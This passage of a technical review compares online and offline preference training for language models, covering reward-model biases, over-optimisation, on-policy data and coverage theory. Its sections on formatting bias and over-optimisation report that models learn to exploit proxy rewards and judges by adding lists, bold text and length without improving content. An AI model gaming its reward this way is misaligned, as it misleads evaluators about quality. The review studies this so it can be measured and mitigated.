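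UltraRM-13B is worse than the original proxy in other ways besides its length bias. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, it scored 62.4% on reasoning and 55.0% on safety, compared with 86.4% and 87.8% for the original proxy. Guessing would give 50%. Dong and colleagues say UltraRM-13B may favour code with many comments that look helpful but are useless to a human reader. They also saw a lower training loss with it, which suggests that its preferences were easier to learn, though not necessarily better, since a rule such as "write more" is also easy to learn. Because the swap changed both accuracy and length bias, it is unclear how much of the drop came from each.

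UltraRM-13B can still be a useful proxy despite a poor result here. The 7B online model, trained on its labels, clearly beat the 7B offline baseline. That baseline was much weaker than the 8B one, and a mediocre reward model may be enough to improve on a weak model.

A reward model trained on more data does not necessarily judge a particular model's responses better, either. Chen, Liu and colleagues compared the preferences of several reward models with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs of responses from Zephyr. A separate reward model trained on 555,000 preference pairs agreed with GPT-4o 65.6% of the time, compared with 69.8% for Zephyr's own implicit reward, which was learned from about 60,000 pairs.

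### Lists and bold text

Length control does not correct for formatting, which can also raise a score without improving the content. To measure this bias, Zhang and colleagues took responses containing a feature such as bold text and removed only that feature, creating 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased judge would choose the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval 2 judge, chose it 89.5% of the time for bold text and 75.75% for lists. The released proxy from *RLHF Workflow* chose it 95.5% and 68.5% of the time. Because the proxy and the judge share this bias, a model can gain on AlpacaEval 2 by learning to format its answers, even with length control. The online 8B model did start to use more bullet points and bold text.

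Very little data is enough to create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback pairs from which they had removed all responses with lists, and it scored the list version higher 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which only the winner had a list, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of bold-text pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

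They next used a reward model biased towards lists and bold text to train the 8B SFT model from *RLHF Workflow*. One run sampled responses to 60,000 prompts from the SFT model and trained on them all at once. The other used the same prompts in three rounds of 20,000, sampling from the latest model each time. Both runs queried the reward model the same number of times, but the iterative one ended with clearly more of both features. After its first 20,000 pairs, it was already about as biased as the single-round run was after 60,000.

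This is close to the control missing from the main 8B comparison, because both runs used the same prompts and the same judge. It shows that repeated sampling amplifies a reward model's mistakes as well as its good judgements. However, part of the effect may come from the iterative run replacing its reference model after every round, which allows more drift than the fixed reference in *RLHF Workflow*.

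Deleting every pair that contains lists or bold text is a poor way to reduce a reward model's preference for formatting, because it removed 57% of the data and made the model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues got better results by training two scores together, one for quality and one for format, with a loss term that penalizes correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. Applying this to both features reduced the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy on RewardBench.

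### Over-optimising the proxy

Wordiness and heavy formatting are examples of over-optimisation, in which a model's proxy score keeps rising after its true quality has stopped improving. Detecting it directly requires a second measure of quality, such as the gold reward model in the 3B experiment. Xiong and colleagues ran multi-step RSO there with one fixed proxy and found the highest gold reward in the third and last step, so over-optimisation had not yet reversed the gains. But the run had only three steps, and the proxy was trained on labels from the gold reward model, so their scores probably agreed more closely than a proxy's scores and real people's judgments would.

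Updating the reward model between rounds should reduce over-optimisation. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the gold one, although the gains levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust approach, but it was less flexible. *RLHF Workflow* instead kept its proxy reward model fixed and continued each round from the last checkpoint.

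Another approach is to change the training objective. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a length penalty with an allowance for mislabelled pairs and a term to counter over-optimisation. In online training, the last term makes the model more likely to try responses that the reference model rarely gives, so that the judge's feedback can correct mistaken estimates.

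| Training | Ordinary DPO | Length penalty only | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 6.29 | 7.30 | 7.61 |
| Online | 6.58 | 6.19 | 7.87 |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. With 805 prompts, the difference between two scores this low has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so none of the gaps is clear evidence of an improvement. Online training was only 0.3 points ahead of offline training with ordinary DPO, and the same with all three changes. The experiment was small. The offline dataset had about 7,000 pairs, and the online runs reused half of it alongside their new samples.

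## Does the advantage hold for other models, and what explains it?

The advantage depends on the starting model. Well-trained 8B chat models gained more from fresh samples of their own, but weaker models often learned more from other models' responses. The most likely reason is that a model learns little from its own samples until some of them are good. The quality of the judge also matters, but it does not explain the whole gap.

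Guo and colleagues, who introduced online AI feedback in 2024, also found that online DPO beat offline DPO in human evaluations. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) then tested possible explanations one at a time in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*. Neither the offline data's coverage (how well its responses represent those the best model would give) nor its quality was enough to explain the gap. They also found that offline training made models better at telling good responses from bad ones, but worse at writing good ones.

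### Models that learn more from other models' responses

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared on-policy and off-policy data using the same prompts. The off-policy pairs were UltraFeedback's existing responses from other models. For the on-policy pairs, the model being trained wrote two responses to each prompt. PairRM, a small model that compares two responses side by side, labelled both sets. The researchers then trained each model for two rounds, with every combination of the two kinds of data.

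The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already received preference training at Meta, while Zephyr-7B and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 had received only supervised fine-tuning.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | – | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| On-policy | – | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
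| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama always gained more from its own responses. For Zephyr, the off-policy pairs were 7 points better in the first round, a gap of nearly four standard errors. After that off-policy round, Zephyr's own responses led by 9.5 points. Phi-2 did slightly better with off-policy pairs throughout, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, again at very low scores.

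The earlier online 7B model of Xiong and colleagues, also trained from the Zephyr SFT model, scored 24.17, about 11 points above its offline baseline. Sun and colleagues brought Zephyr to 20.77 with one round of offline training and 23.77 with two. If the scores are comparable, most of that 11-point lead came from a weak baseline.

### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely writes a good response, so pairs of its own responses provide little information about the judge's preferences, and varied responses from other models are more useful. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the model writes good responses often enough to learn from comparing them, and the quality of the data matters more than its variety.

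To find out which stage a model is in, they have the judge compare each of the model's two responses with each of the two off-policy ones for 2,000 prompts. The boundary score is the share of these comparisons that the model's responses win. The printed formula counts off-policy wins instead, but the algorithm and the results only make sense if the score counts the model's wins. A score above 0.5 favours on-policy data. Llama started at 0.62, Zephyr at 0.40 and Phi-2 at 0.23. One round of off-policy training raised Zephyr's score to 0.66.

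The score failed in one case, when Zephyr scored 0.58 after a round of training on its own responses but improved more from off-policy pairs in the next round. GPT-4, with a correction for length, preferred Zephyr's responses to the off-policy ones only 46% of the time, so PairRM had probably overrated Zephyr's. A model's stage therefore depends on the model, the judge and the available off-policy data.

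Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs of responses written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These were off-policy for Zephyr, but GPT-4 preferred them to UltraFeedback's chosen responses about 59% of the time. Zephyr reached only 13.53 when trained on them in the first round, about the same as with its own responses. When trained on them after an off-policy first round, it reached 29.32, compared with 23.77 with more UltraFeedback pairs and 33.28 with its own responses. The Llama pairs therefore produced more than half of the on-policy lead in the second round without any on-policy data.

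The first-round result is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the greater diversity of the UltraFeedback pairs, but they measure diversity by the gap between the log-probabilities a model gives the chosen and rejected responses. This gap is closer to a measure of how much the responses within each pair differ than of how varied the dataset is.

The 8B model of Dong and colleagues fits the two-stage account poorly. It started at 10.2 on AlpacaEval 2, close to Zephyr's 8.12, and reached 31.3 without any offline pairs, so a low starting score does not mean that a model needs off-policy data first. This does not refute the account, because an off-policy first round might have raised the final score further. The model's preferred responses were also each the best of eight, whereas Zephyr's were the better of two. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of eight is on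 average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.56 for the better of two. Dong and colleagues' model therefore had much better examples to learn from than Zephyr did, relative to its usual output.

### How often to refresh the samples

In most of these comparisons, the source of the responses and their quality change together. Lanchantin and colleagues changed only how often they updated the model that generated the responses. In their offline run, the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supplied all the responses, and the online runs used the same prompts and judge. This is essentially the control missing from the 8B comparison in *RLHF Workflow*.

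The chat experiments used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval 2 results below, with length control, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Model updated for sampling | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
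| Never (offline DPO) | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Every 100 updates | Unstable | Unstable | 58.9 |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 | – |
| Every update (online DPO) | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval 2, and semi-online training, with a refresh every 5 or 10 updates, achieved most of that gain. The gap in mathematics was only 5 points, but it is better evidence in one respect because a program checked the answers. That gain cannot come from longer responses or a reward model's bias toward certain formatting.

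The chat result has its own weaknesses. Responses grew longer during online training, so Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward. The online chat model's score on Math500, a mathematics benchmark, also fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Refreshing every 100 updates was unstable for chat, so the experiment provides little evidence about the much longer rounds of *RLHF Workflow*.

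Kim and colleagues found a smaller gap in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the judge when training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 31.97 on AlpacaEval 2 before training. Three passes over the first round's samples raised the score to 41.26, and three rounds of new samples raised it to 45.44. The difference of 4.2 points is less than two standard errors. Their summarisation experiment is more convincing because they repeated it five times. With a 1.4B model, offline DPO levelled off and then declined after the first pass over the data, while on-policy DPO kept improving.

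### Better pairs or a different loss

Some of the benefit of online training may come from higher-quality chosen responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained an 8B model on different pairings. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best, varying the rejected response changed the win rate by only 2.9 points.

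This suggests that most of the benefit of best-and-worst sampling comes from the best responses. It could also explain why repeated rounds help, since a better model generates better responses to use as the chosen ones.

Pan and colleagues derive what DPO does with a given dataset, assuming that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

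At $\beta = 0.1$, if a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, DPO multiplies its probability by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, before rescaling. If a response appears in neither set, the data give no direct reason to make it more likely.

A small amount of on-policy data can be enough to raise the win rate. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with pairs containing on-policy rejected responses, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4. The same change raised it only from 25.8 to 27.7 when the chosen responses were poor. Doubling the on-policy share to 20% did not help further in either case.

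In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) closed the gap without any on-policy data by changing the training procedure in two ways. They regularly replaced the reference model with the model from the previous training step, and they limited how far each token's probability could move from the reference. Tokens whose probability ratio falls outside 0.22 to 4.48 stop contributing to the update.

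The test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with ArmoRM scoring both the offline and the online responses. Ordinary online training achieved 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of offline training, depending on the loss function. With the two changes, offline training matched online training for DPO and two other methods. Most of the improvement came from replacing the reference model.

The method needs suitable offline data. Liu and colleagues got much worse results with the quarter of responses to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability, where the typical probability per token was between about 36% and 70%. They present the match with online training as an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

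Replacing the reference also allows the unlimited drift that Xiong and colleagues warned about. Kim and colleagues argue that, in the limit, the model would give only the highest-scoring response. In mathematics, however, Lanchantin and colleagues found that a fixed reference made responses more likely to shrink and performance more likely to collapse. The best choice of reference seems to depend on the task.

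### The coverage explanation

Ranking the current model's samples will not reveal a response that the model almost never gives, even if the best model would give it often. Xiong and colleagues address this problem with deliberate exploration. The algorithm for which they prove a guarantee takes one response from the current best model and the other from a second model, chosen to differ from the first where the reward estimates are most uncertain.

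It is impractical to find that second model for a large neural network, so developers instead pair the best and worst responses, which the theorem does not cover. Kim and colleagues point out that the guarantee also requires more rounds as the number of features used to describe a response grows. The experiments used three rounds.

Kim and colleagues prove that plain on-policy DPO can improve its own coverage without deliberate exploration. The first batch of comparisons contains some information about the best model, so training on that batch brings the current model closer to it. The improved model then generates more informative samples, so the next batch brings it closer still.

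Let $R$ be the largest possible distance between the starting model and the best model, measured in their parameters. Let $C$ measure how badly a model that far away can cover the best one, with 1 meaning perfect coverage. To bring the parameter error down to $\varepsilon$, the number of comparisons needed in the worst case is roughly

$$n_{\mathrm{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\mathrm{on\text{-}policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

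leaving out constants and smaller factors. For a fixed $R$, the cost of poor coverage grows as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for on-policy DPO and as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for offline DPO. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these factors are about 2.3 and 100.

The total reduction in comparisons is smaller, because on-policy DPO still needs at least $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ of them. Suppose $C$ is 1,000 and $R$ is 5. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes 100,000 comparisons offline and about 3,900 on-policy. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10 million offline and 250,000 on-policy. For still smaller errors, the reduction stays at a factor of $C/R^2$, which is 40 in this example.

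The proof makes strong assumptions. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the judge must label each pair according to the true preference probabilities. A proxy reward model only approximates those probabilities, so the language model converges on the proxy's preferences instead. The language model must also have one adjustable weight for each of a fixed set of features, and some setting of those weights must produce the best model. Each round needs a large enough batch, and how large depends on the starting model's coverage. *RLHF Workflow* also departs from this set-up because it pairs the best and worst responses and always labels the higher-scoring one as the winner.

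The theorem may still help explain why Zephyr did better with off-policy data at first. It compares on-policy DPO with DPO on offline data sampled from the same starting model. If other models wrote the offline responses, their coverage replaces the starting model's in the formula. UltraFeedback's responses probably included good answers that Zephyr would rarely have written. A weak model may also cover good answers so poorly that one round of its own samples is too small for the fast improvement to begin.

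### Do reward models generalise better?

Coverage does not explain how a proxy reward model trained only on old comparisons can help. Xiong, Dong and their colleagues guessed that learning to judge responses generalises better than learning to write them. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* by giving offline and iterative DPO the same initial comparisons from HH-RLHF. A gold reward model labelled the data and scored the final models.

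For iterative DPO, Zhang and colleagues first trained a separate reward model, which they call an explicit preference model, starting from the same SFT checkpoint as the language model and using the same pairs. They then used it to label new responses over three rounds. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO with both a 1.4B and a 2.8B language model. The explicit model was also more accurate on generated responses than the implicit reward of the DPO-trained model. They conclude that explicit preference modelling accounts for part of the gap, alongside on-policy sampling.

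They then used the explicit model to improve offline training. Their method, DP3O, trains on both which response won and the explicit model's estimate of the probability that it would win. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO, took about 42% less training time, and didn't need to generate new responses in each round.

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) compared how well explicit reward models and DPO-trained models judge responses, using models with 125 million and 500 million parameters. On average, the explicit reward models agreed with human labels 64.8% of the time, while the DPO-trained models agreed 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. According to the paper, the DPO-trained models ranked responses by raw probability instead of by DPO's implicit reward, which may make the comparison unfair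 to them.

Explicit reward models are not always better judges than implicit ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o more often than a separate reward model did, although the two had learned from different data. Better judging also can't explain the whole advantage of online training. In chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, training on fresh samples worked much better than offline training, even though the same reward model labelled both sets of responses.
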